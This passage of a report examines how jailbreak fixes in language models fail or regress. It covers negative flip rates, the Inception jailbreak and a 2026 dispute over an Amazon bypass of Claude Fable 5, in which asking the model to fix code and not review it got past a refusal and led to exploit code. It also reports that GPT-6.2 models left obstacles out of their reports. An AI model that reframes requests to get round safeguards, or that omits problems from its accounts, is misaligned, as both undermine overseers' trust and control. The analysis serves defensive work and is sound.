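| Safety classifier | Immediate for a new threshold, longer for retraining | Many: retraining cut unseen variants by 93.6% in one simulation | Low for small filters; hours of expert work for the best layered systems | A separate classifier is unaffected, but users can remove it from a downloaded model | Blocks harmless requests |
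| Refusal fine-tuning | One training run | From a single wording to a broad disposition | Very low after training on fixed attacks; better after training against an automated attacker | Low: even harmless data can weaken refusals | Refuses harmless requests |
| Editing | Quick for a few facts | Rephrased questions about the same fact, with mixed results | Untested | Untested | Can damage unrelated abilities |
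| Unlearning | One training run | Few: rewording or translation can bring answers back | Low: jailbreaks can recover the knowledge | Low with early methods, better with newer ones | Can damage related abilities |
| Rollback | About a day | All inputs, if the last update caused the fault | None against attacks that also work on the older version | Untested | Loses the update's improvements |
| Filtering the training data | Requires a new model | Broad for knowledge, poor for behaviour | Low if the prompt supplies the missing information | The highest of these routes, but limited | Little damage in small models |

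## How often do fixed weaknesses return in later versions?

A fix can also fail without an attack, when the developer releases a new version. Researchers have found that new versions often fail at tasks the old version handled correctly, but they have mostly measured this on ordinary abilities such as mathematics and programming. It is much less clear how often a fixed jailbreak comes back.

### Why a fix can vanish

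A new version of a program normally starts as a copy of the old one. After Henson added the length check to OpenSSL, later versions contained it unless a programmer took it out, and other developers could see such a deletion in the record of changes. Software teams can still lose a fix by editing the code, as Apple did when it reorganised Safari's code and reversed part of an old repair.

A language model can lose a fix even if nobody changes the fix itself. This is most likely when the developer moves to a new base model. Suppose refusal fine-tuning changed the old model's weights from θ to θ + Δ. If the developer then pretrains a new model from scratch, adding Δ to its weights would make no sense, because they have no particular relation to θ and may differ in number. The developer can reuse only the examples that produced Δ, and must train the new model on them and check whether the result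 is as good.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) explain in *Positive-Congruent Training* that a new model is normally not "close" to an old one unless the developer forces it to be. Training starts from random weights, and two runs with the same design and data can produce very different models. The two models then make about the same number of mistakes, but on different cases.

Further training on the same base model can also undo a fix, because it changes the weights that produce the refusals. Similarly, when Arif and colleagues trained their learned prefixes against two more faults, most of the toxicity that the first round had removed returned.

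Fixes outside the weights are easier to keep. A developer can put the same external classifier in front of the new model, or copy the system prompt. But later changes to either can undo a fix. If the developer raises the classifier's threshold because biologists complain that it blocks legitimate requests, a disguised request that it used to block may get through again. A system prompt is text in a file, so it can lose a fix the same way ordinary code does. xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 partly on outdated instructions that a code update had restored.

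Finally, the product may send the request to a different model, as Fable 5 does when its classifiers block one. A fix in Fable 5's weights doesn't affect the other model's answers.

### The negative flip rate

Yan and colleagues, who worked on image recognition at Amazon, used the term "negative flip" for a case that the old version of a model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of tested cases that are negative flips. A positive flip is a mistake that the new version corrects.

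Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests on two versions of a model. The old version passes 950 and the new one 970.

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passed | 930 | 20 | 950 |
| Old version failed | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

The pass rate rose by two percentage points, but 20 tests that used to pass now fail, a negative flip rate of 2%. This can't be worked out from the totals alone, because 950 and 970 passes are consistent with any number of negative flips from 0 to 30.

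Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide instead by the number of cases that the old version got right, which gives 20/950, or 2.1%. The difference is small here but large for a weak model. If the old version had passed only 100 tests and the new one failed 20 of those, the failures would be 2% of all tests but 20% of the tests the old version had passed. The second rate comes closer to measuring how many fixes survive an update.

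Yan and colleagues also compare the rate with chance. If the two versions' failures were unrelated, the new version would fail about 3% of the 950 tests that the old one passed, or 28.5. It actually failed 20 of them, which is 70% of that number. So in this example, the old version's pass on a test is only weak evidence that the new version will pass it too.

For someone who asks ordinary questions, the average is a reasonable summary, and the new version is better. But an attacker can save old jailbreaks, try them all on each new version and use any that work again.

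Counting flips is harder when the model picks its words partly at random. If a model has a 0.98 probability of passing each of 1,000 tests and you run it through them twice without changing it, on average about 20 tests (1,000 × 0.98 × 0.02) will go from pass to fail. That is as many flips as in the example, with no update. Sheng and Lu avoided the problem by having each model always choose its most likely next token. They also cite Jon-Paul Cacioli, who argued in 2026 that sampling each answer repeatedly is a more reliable way to measure change. For a jailbreak, that means comparing success rates. A prompt that worked once in 100 tries on the old version and 15 times in 100 on the new one has almost certainly become more effective, but a difference between one success and none could easily be luck.

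### How much updates break

The early measurements were on image classifiers. Yan and colleagues compared two models with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both got 78.3% of the test images right, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images, which implies that switching from one to the other would change about 5.2% of the answers from right to wrong (the negative flip rate). Even moving from AlexNet, a 2012 model, to the far more accurate ResNet-152 changed 3% of all answers from right to wrong.

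Language models have the same problem. In *MUSCLE*, an Apple study, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) found that negative flip rates could reach 60% or more when they updated the base model used for various tasks. Flips were more common when the new model was only slightly better overall. Some were trivial, because tasks like summarising a conversation are scored on a continuous scale, where even a slight drop counts as a flip.

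A hosted model can change like this while its name stays the same. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to reason step by step when asked.

Sheng and Lu's measurements from August 2026 are much more systematic. They cover five updates in which a small downloadable model replaced an older one from the same family, such as the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, with six tests for each update. Average accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons. The next table gives the lowest and highest results among the five updates.

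| Test | Change in average accuracy (percentage points) | Share of previously right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | −0.6 to +14.2 | 24.7% to 29.3% |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29.4% to 47.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 to +35.6 | 2.6% to 23.6% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5.2% to 55.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10.4% to 25.4% |
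| MBPP (programming) | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10.1% to 14.0% |

Asked which animal is the loudest on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but its successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey. The worst result came from a minor update to a model by the French company Mistral. The new version failed 248 of the 449 harder mathematics problems that the old version had solved, even though its average score on that test rose by 1.8 points.

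Part of this is due to chance rather than lost ability. The models had to answer the multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, and on GPQA, which offers four options per question, they did little better than guessing. If one version guesses correctly, a later version that also guesses will get the same question wrong three times out of four. Chance is a weaker explanation for the mathematics and programming results, since a model is very unlikely to produce a working program by guessing.

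Developers might be able to predict which behaviours an update will break by checking where the old model was unsure. Sheng and Lu tested this by pairing an answer that the update broke with one that it preserved, and counting how often the old model had been less confident about the broken one. This was true for 74% to 84% of pairs on MMLU-Pro, so low confidence was a useful warning there. On HumanEval it was true for 44% to 64%, which is not much better than chance. They also tried signals that compare the two versions directly, but none of these worked best across all tasks and updates.

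They then tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In the three cases they worked through, their signals for comparing versions caught between 27% and 31% of the negative flips, but accuracy clearly improved in only one, because the old model also got some requests wrong that the new one would have got right. They had also picked the signals after seeing the results. Using this method to preserve safety fixes would also mean keeping the old model in service, with all the weaknesses that the new one no longer had.

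These figures may not apply to jailbreaks. The tests measured ability, not safety, and the models had 7 to 9 billion weights, came out between late 2023 and April 2025 and ran without a reasoning phase. Developers also try to preserve refusals, whereas probably nobody at Mistral was trying to preserve those 449 solutions in particular. But the results do show that a model can lose a behaviour in an update even when its average score rises.

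### Safety tests across versions

*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) introduced the term "robustness negative flip" for the safety counterpart to a negative flip, in which an update makes a model less resistant to attack. A developer could count these flips in language models by running the same jailbreaks against successive versions and recording the result of each jailbreak on each version.

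Published comparisons mostly give averages. *JailMeter* (2026) covers 11 jailbreak methods and 12 models, four from Meta's Llama series and eight from OpenAI's GPT series. Success rates fell overall from older to newer models, especially within the same family. Model size partly offset this decline, because large models are better at carrying out complicated prompts and so can be more vulnerable once an attacker has got past their safety training.

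The security company 0DIN's falling jailbreak totals for three successive Claude models have the same limitation. Hall describes each release as blocking more of the techniques that had worked on the one before. The totals fit that description, but they could also have fallen if some of the 11 jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 had failed on Opus 4.8. Checking this would require a list of which jailbreaks worked on each model.

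The success rates of individual attacks don't always change in line with the average. GPT-4o was far more resistant than GPT-3.5 Turbo to optimised strings of characters, but slightly more vulnerable to requests written in the past tense.

Developers sometimes report such losses themselves. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two of OpenAI's alignment tests because they left obstacles out of their reports, although they scored about the same on most of the others. Like their weaker resistance to jailbreaks, these are regressions in the ordinary sense, since the earlier model behaved better. It's less clear that an earlier fix was lost, because GPT-6 Astra may never have needed a specific fix for leaving out obstacles. OpenAI found the problem before the release and could add instructions to Codex, which is a good reason to run the same tests on every version.

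### The Inception jailbreak

A jailbreak called Inception reportedly still worked on Claude more than a year and a half after its discoverer, security researcher Dave Kuszmar, reported it. The technique relies on a fictional scenario and worked on the products of eight companies. It was one of the two techniques in the CERT Coordination Center's April 2025 vulnerability note.

The note's statement that vendors had altered their services is weaker evidence of a fix than it sounds. The CERT Coordination Center notified Anthropic on March 6, 2025, but its entry for the company lists the status as "Unknown" for both techniques and records no statement. The entries for Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X are the same. The note includes a company statement only from DeepSeek, which did not describe a specific change.

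Kuszmar wrote about his work in *IEEE Spectrum* in July 2026. According to a summary, AInauten News' *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026), he had found several techniques that worked on nearly all major models, and he called for companies to slow down deployment and be more open. *Anthropic* (2026), from the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, reports that he found seven techniques, that two of them worked on Claude, and that Anthropic marked his reports of those two "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock market launch on November 19 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #86*, 2026), he tried Inception again, and exactly the same prompts still worked.

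There are at least three explanations, and they would call for different remedies:

- Anthropic fixed the weakness and a later model lost the fix. This would be a regression, and it is plausible because Anthropic released several generations of Claude in between.
- Anthropic never fixed it. "Resolved" may only mean that someone closed the report, for example because they judged the harm to be small. The CERT Coordination Center itself considered the two techniques to be of low severity on their own.
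- Anthropic made the prompts work less often but not never, so someone who tried often enough would still succeed.

Calling this case a regression would require a test from between the two dates in which Claude reliably refused these prompts. The vendors' entries in the CERT note and the word "resolved" can't replace such a test. The case is good evidence, if Kuszmar's account is accurate, that a label on a report can't be relied on, but it isn't a confirmed example of a fix that later stopped working.

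According to iGuRu.gr, Kuszmar complained that even the most basic blacklist would have caught the prompts. That's true of identical wording, but a blacklist would have done little against anyone who reworded them. A stronger criticism is that retesting the exact prompts before each release would have taken almost no effort.

It is hard for outsiders to check whether a fixed weakness has returned when the company's reply is vague. An earlier report by Kuszmar led to the CERT Coordination Center's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), about a jailbreak that used questions about a period in history. Christopher Cullen, who wrote the note, included a statement from OpenAI, in which the company thanked Kuszmar and wrote that it was constantly working to make its models more robust. Outsiders can't retest that statement as they could a claim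 that a particular version refuses a certain prompt.

### What it would take to know the rate

None of these studies gives the share of fixed weaknesses that return. Software researchers can estimate such rates because the patches, the later corrections and the dates are often public. For models, somebody would need a record of the following for each weakness:

1. The exact prompts, along with some variants that the developer did not use in the fix.
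2. The success rate before the fix and just after it, each from many attempts.
3. The success rate on every later version of the complete product, with its classifiers and system prompt.
4. The date and kind of each change, so that a return can be traced to a new base model, further training or a different threshold.

The third item has to include every version, because even a low rate of return per release adds up. If each release independently brought back 3% of the fixed weaknesses, about 14% would have returned at least once after five releases and about 26% after ten.

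The record would also need a rule for what counts as fixed. If the success rate of attacks on a weakness never fell below, say, 1%, later successes would count as a failed fix and not a regression. Without such a rule, a case like Inception could be counted as either.

Developers presumably have much of this data already, and outside testers could provide some of it. 0DIN, for instance, could publish a table showing which models each numbered jailbreak works on, without revealing the prompts.

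### Regression suites

Bland's nine tests were enough to cover OpenSSL's heartbeat. A regression suite (a collection of such tests) for a model would contain the prompts from every weakness the developer has fixed, along with variants of them. It would also contain harmless requests that resemble those prompts, because a new version can regress by refusing too much.

The developer has to run each prompt many times and decide what counts as a failure. Suppose the suite has 1,000 jailbreak prompts, the new version gives a harmful answer to each one 0.1% of the time, and the developer runs each prompt 100 times. That requires 100,000 answers, which is practical for short prompts but much harder for agent tasks that run for hours. If a single harmful answer counts as a failure, about 95 of the prompts will fail by chance, even if the old version had the same 0.1% rate. The developer should therefore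 rerun the prompts that fail and compare their rates of harmful answers with the old version's.

If the automated grader changes between two versions of the model, for example because the grader is itself a model that has been updated, the suite may show a regression when only the grading has changed. It's safer to keep the old model's answers and regrade both sets with the same grader.

The suite also has to test the product as customers use it, including any classifiers. But when a classifier blocks a jailbreak, the test will pass even if the underlying model has lost its own resistance, and the loss will appear only when someone retunes the classifier or reaches the model by another route. Running the suite both with and without the classifiers would reveal the loss.

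Deciding what to do when a test fails is harder. A programmer can compare two versions of the code and look for the change that broke the test. A model developer can add the failed prompts to the training data, but a better score on those prompts is then only weak evidence that the broader fault is fixed, as it was with Claude and the familiar dilemmas. Someone therefore has to keep writing new tests as the old ones leak into training data or stop being useful.

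Developers can also train a new version to keep what the old one got right. Yan and colleagues did this for image classifiers by adding a penalty to the usual loss:

λ × Σ [α + β · c(x)] × D(new(x), old(x)).

D measures how far apart the outputs of the two versions are, and c(x) is 1 if the old version got the case x right and 0 otherwise. A large β makes the new model imitate the old one mostly where the old one was right, and leaves it freer to differ where the old one was wrong. When the same design was trained twice, this method cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the overall error rate hardly changed (30.3% to 30.5%). Simply giving the previously correct cases more weight in training lowered the negative flip rate only to 5.72%, and on a second set of images raised it from 7.77% to 11.07%.

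For language models, Echterhoff and colleagues trained an adapter, a small add-on to the model, to be compatible with the old version. This reduced negative flips and kept most of the new version's improvement. Both methods were meant for ordinary accuracy, and neither result shows that the method would preserve a jailbreak fix. The methods can preserve only behaviour the developer has examples of, so unrecorded variants of an attack could start working again.

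## What happened when the US government demanded a fix in June 2026?

A regression test is useful only once people agree on what counts as fixed. In June 2026, there was no such agreement when the US government pressed Anthropic to fix a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, and the company took its two most powerful models offline for almost three weeks.

### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, June 9. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government the date several times and nobody had objected. A source close to Anthropic also told the Miami Herald that the government had helped test the model and approved its release.

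Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was testing the new model that week. Its researchers found a way around the safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the finding then reached the government almost by accident. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) says instead that Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

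The government and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday, June 12. Officials told Cai and Haslett that they had tried for 24 hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings, and felt they had "proof". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls and argued that this bypass was much less dangerous than a jailbreak that removes all the safeguards. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a national security threat, with no further details.

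The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. as an "is-informed letter", which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of such controls on AI models unprecedented. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States, because US export rules count that as an export too. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because it relied on powers that lawmakers had not designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

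### A request to fix some code

Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She described the report in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, where she wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read it. In an interview with The Atlantic that Willison (2026) quotes, she said Anthropic was not paying her.

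By her account, the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted some. It refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to fix the code instead. They then turned its output into scripts for testing the patches, which took several manual steps. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* quotes her as saying that someone could develop such scripts further into proof-of-concept code, which shows that a vulnerability is exploitable.

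Moussouris considered this the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defenders, and not a bypass. But Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a vulnerability before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to learn where a program is weak. Anthropic's rules for the classifiers don't settle whether this was a bypass. They count fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities as benign, and automatic generation of exploits as something to block. Amazon's technique started with such fixes and, in one case, ended with code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic disclosed that case on June 30. Its first public response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), had mentioned only the discovery of a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

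Anthropic then tested weaker models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in the report. It also found that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that Fable 5's answers in the report gave attackers nothing new.

It is weaker evidence that the technique itself was harmless. The vulnerabilities were simple, so it isn't surprising that weaker models could find them. The more worrying possibility was that the same request might make Fable 5 reveal a vulnerability that no other public model could find. Anthropic wrote that the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it described no test on harder code.

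### Did Anthropic refuse to fix it?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the government's version on social media the next day. He wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused" (quoted in ANI's *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI*, 2026). He said the government had acted reluctantly and hoped to lift the controls soon. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access. Senior officials called the controls a last resort, according to Fortune (2026).

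The officials had some reason to distrust Anthropic's assurances. The company had said repeatedly that models of this class had hacking skills too dangerous for general release, and it had justified releasing Fable 5 by pointing to the strength of its safeguards. Then one of its main investors reported that those safeguards had failed. A short pause while engineers investigated would have been an ordinary form of containment, though a very expensive one for a product with so many users.

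Anthropic's June 12 statement mostly addressed whether the finding justified a recall, and did not mention a repair. The company argued that if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall, no developer could release a new model, because every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreaks. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a transparent process for doing so. Kahn reports that about 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls. They argued that other models, including Chinese ones, could review code in much the same way, so the controls took a good tool away from defenders without stopping attackers.

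It is unclear what the government was asking for. Sacks wrote only about the jailbreak that Amazon had found, but Herrera and Nolan, citing other press accounts, write that officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Anthropic could block one technique, given some time, but could not honestly have promised to block them all, because nobody knows how. If officials wanted the narrower fix, Sacks's complaint is partly fair, because Amodei could at least have offered to start on it that Friday, though 90 minutes was hardly enough to retrain and test a classifier. If they wanted the broader one, Amodei had little choice but to refuse.

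Earlier disputes make the demand even harder to interpret. The administration had clashed with Anthropic over military use of its models and declared the company a supply chain risk. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released, after Anthropic had expanded the list of organisations with access to Mythos. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes. But if some officials objected in general to foreign access to such a capable model, a better classifier would not have satisfied them.

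### What the new classifier fixed

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday, June 16, the talks had reached an impasse. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. The decision to let Mythos 5 return first, for selected users, suggests that the government cared about who had access as well as what the safeguards could block.

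The fix was a new classifier that Anthropic trained while working closely with the government. It blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it addresses only that technique, and the underlying model can still find vulnerabilities.

The fix also does little to keep the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report from an attacker. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests, so a user whose request Fable 5 declines may still get a similar answer. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that only abilities beyond those of other models need blocking. But it means that the fix's practical benefit is in blocking help with harder vulnerabilities that Opus 4.8 would miss, and Anthropic has published no results on those.

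The new classifier produced more false positives in routine coding and debugging. This was predictable because an honest programmer and an attacker can send the same request with the same code. The classifier can't distinguish who will use the answer to break into something, so it can only block more requests from both. Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase, but programmers would notice even a small one because they send a model many requests. If the new classifier wrongly blocked an extra 0.5% of requests, a programmer who sent 100 a day would run into an extra block about every other day.

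Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She was wrong if a fix means blocking the reported technique, since Anthropic did that within three weeks. But she seems to have been right that the attempt would make the model worse, and the people affected are mostly the programmers she wanted to protect.

### Does it help to keep trying?

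If the classifier blocks a technique 99% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker needs 69 tries for an even chance of getting past it once. The government had demanded the fix on national security grounds, so it also matters whether the attacker gets anything useful. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help a cyberattacker. The calculation therefore also needs the probability that a response that gets past the classifier is useful.

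Let q be the chance that an attempt gets past the classifier, and h the chance that the resulting answer is useful to an attacker. After k independent attempts, the chance of at least one useful answer is

1 − (1 − qh)^k.

Anthropic puts q below 0.01 and, in effect, h at zero. If h is zero, an attacker gains nothing by retrying. If h is 0.05, meaning that one in twenty of the answers that get through is useful, then qh is at most 0.0005, and a 50% chance of success takes about 1,400 attempts or more. The retry calculation still applies, but its result depends mainly on h, which Anthropic has described only in words.

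Measuring h would take a lot of work. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the answers that get through are useful, testers would have to examine about 300 of them and find none useful. With q at 0.01, collecting that many would take around 30,000 attempts. Testers would also have to consider whether several vague answers about the same program are useful when combined, which the formula ignores.

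Nobody has a reason to retry for the easy vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, since other models will find them at the first attempt. Retrying would make sense only for someone who wanted Fable 5's help with a vulnerability that weaker models can't find. Anthropic could notice such a person, because it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to look for jailbreaks, and hundreds of similar requests from one account would stand out.

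Rewording the request may work better than repeating it. The figure of over 99% is for the specific technique in the report, and Anthropic has not published a figure for variants. In the simulated updates by Peng and colleagues, retrained classifiers were less effective against unseen variants than against known strategies, and the same may be true of Anthropic's.

### Tests by outsiders

There was at least one other reported way around Fable 5's safeguards besides the Amazon technique. The security expert Bruce Schneier noted on June 23 that someone had bypassed them within days of the launch, but he gave no details (Schneier 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*). Commenters on his post credited Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher known for jailbreaking nearly every major model. One commenter doubted that the jailbreak meant much, because few people have Pliny's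 skills. Anthropic classed all the jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, examined the safeguards before and after the update. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". This endorsement is useful because it came from within the department that had issued the order. But it doesn't show how much the update helped, since it also covered the earlier version, which had let Amazon's technique through.

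Fable 5 has also done well in later comparisons, such as FAR.AI's, and it entered the August ranking by the security company F5 (2026) in first place for security. These comparisons measure general resistance, and none reports a retest of Amazon's technique, so Anthropic is still the only source for the figure of over 99%.

### Ordering a fix without a test

A single request with a false length could show whether a server was still vulnerable to Heartbleed. The government and Anthropic had no comparable test on June 12. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the government had presented its evidence only verbally. Engineers who wanted to comply had no list of prompts to block and no success rate to aim for.

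A usable order to fix a model weakness would have to settle several things in advance:

- which prompts the testers will use, including variants that the developer has not seen
- how many times they will try each prompt, and how many successes they will accept
- what makes an answer harmful, and whether an answer that weaker models can also give counts
- how many harmless requests the repaired product may block
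- who runs the test

The dispute was mainly about the third item. Anthropic compared Fable 5's answers with those of other models and concluded that the technique did no harm, while officials maintained that it unlocked dangerous abilities. The two sides drew opposite conclusions from the same report because they had never agreed on a baseline. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale that would supply one by measuring a jailbreak against the tools already available.

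A limit on false positives matters just as much. Anthropic could have satisfied an order that mentioned only the jailbreak by blocking nearly all programming questions. A company whose main product is offline also has a strong incentive to block too much, since it loses far more from another week of suspension than from annoying some programmers. Anthropic accepted more false positives and promised to reduce them later. It is hard to judge whether the extra security was worth it without knowing how many requests Anthropic blocked by mistake.

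The episode may also affect how companies handle the next report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. In this case Amazon did tell Anthropic, and the model was offline within days. Another developer might now hesitate to give outsiders early access, and an investor might hesitate to mention a finding to an official. But a developer who expects the government to step in has more reason to act on a report at once.

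The government also ended the controls without publicly setting a standard for the fix. Reuters saw the letter that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent on June 30, and its reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman write that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for its current and future models and to inform it of malicious activity. DW reports that Anthropic also promised to look for security problems proactively. These commitments concern Anthropic's conduct, and neither report mentions a success rate that the classifier had to reach. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks its commitments or "should circumstances change", which could presumably include the discovery of another jailbreak.

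## Do deadlines from software security make sense for models?

When the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take Fable 5 offline, neither side could cite an established deadline. Software security has deadlines for when a researcher publishes a bug, how quickly an owner has to install a fix, and how quickly a manufacturer has to report an attack. Not all of the reasons for these deadlines apply to language models.

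### Ninety days, soon thirty

Google's Project Zero researchers used to let the maker of a program decide when the public would learn about a bug. Under that policy, many fixes took over six months and some never came (Project Zero, 2019). So the team began publishing the details 90 days after telling the maker about a bug, even if there was no fix. By July 2025, only 95 of 2,131 bugs had become public without a fix, and one company had become 40% faster at responding.

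From 2021, makers who met the deadline got extra time for their users to install the patch. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a bug patched on day 47 and made public 30 days later, on day 77.

Project Zero has ended that arrangement because of AI. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced on November 13, 2026 that Project Zero will publish each bug 90 days after reporting it, regardless of when the fix arrives. The period falls to 60 days on February 2, 2027, and to 30 days on January 3, 2028. Attackers who use language models find bugs faster, so one of them is more likely to already have the bug that Project Zero is reporting. They can also work out a bug from its patch almost at once, which makes the extra 30 days pointless. And Project Zero now finds several bugs a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it can't negotiate over each one.

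A simple model shows how much the first of these reasons matters. Suppose attackers find a particular bug at a constant rate of λ per day. The chance that they have found it within T days is

1 − e^(−λT).

If λ is 0.001, the chance is 9% after 90 days and 3% after 30. If AI raises λ to 0.01, the chance is 59% after 90 days and 26% after 30. These rates are illustrative, but they show why a period that was tolerable when bugs stayed private for months may now be too long.

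Bugs are also harder to keep secret. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found an unpublished bug even though he knew only roughly what it was about.

Anthropic has made a similar change for the bugs that Claude finds in other people's software. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives makers 30 days for serious bugs and 45 for others from January 1, 2027, down from 90. Makers have seven days if attackers are already exploiting the bug. Project Zero doesn't vary its deadline by severity, because severity affects how much damage a bug can do, not how likely attackers are to find it.

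It's doubtful that software makers can keep up. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists 57 bugs from 2026 that makers had fixed by November 3. The median fix took 42 days, and only 19 fixes arrived within 30 days. Another six bugs had passed the 90-day deadline with no fix, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. Volunteers who maintain free software are further behind. By early November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%.

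The companies that receive most of Project Zero's reports had warned against an abrupt change. They feared that unfixed bugs would reach attackers, that engineers would fix bugs with a deadline before more severe bugs that had none, and that companies unable to meet the deadline would stop trying. For these reasons, Project Zero is shortening the period in steps.

### Three days to install, 24 hours to report

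The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sets deadlines for federal agencies to patch the software they use. In June 2026, CISA (2026) combined two older sets of rules into Binding Operational Directive 26-04. An agency now has to ask whether the vulnerable machine is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are known to have exploited the vulnerability, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it gives them total control.

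Under CISA's new rules, an agency has three days to deal with an exploited vulnerability on an exposed machine if attackers can either automate the attack or gain total control. Other vulnerabilities get 14 days, 60 days or until the next upgrade, according to 陳 (2026), in *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*, a report for the Taiwanese site iThome. Most exploited vulnerabilities previously had a deadline of 14 to 21 days. CISA also accepts containment for the worst vulnerabilities, so an agency can meet the three-day deadline by switching the software off or taking the system off the internet.

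CISA gave AI as one reason for the change, since AI may shorten the time between a patch and the first attack. It set such a deadline in October, when it gave federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, according to a report that Tuesday (DiMolfetta (2026), *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

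*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and objects that three days is feasible only if a patch or workaround already exists. Figures from the email company Paubox support the first complaint. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the entries on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, and the median time was 43 days. But under the directive, only 1% of vulnerabilities at one large agency fell into the three-day class, and 60% could wait for the next upgrade.

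Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required a manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a vulnerability in its product to send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. A final report is due 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available, but these provisions don't set a deadline for the measure itself. The reports go to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, so that they can warn others while the manufacturer is still working on the problem. The EU passed the law in 2024, so the AI-found bugs of 2026 did not change these periods.

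### Deadlines for AI companies

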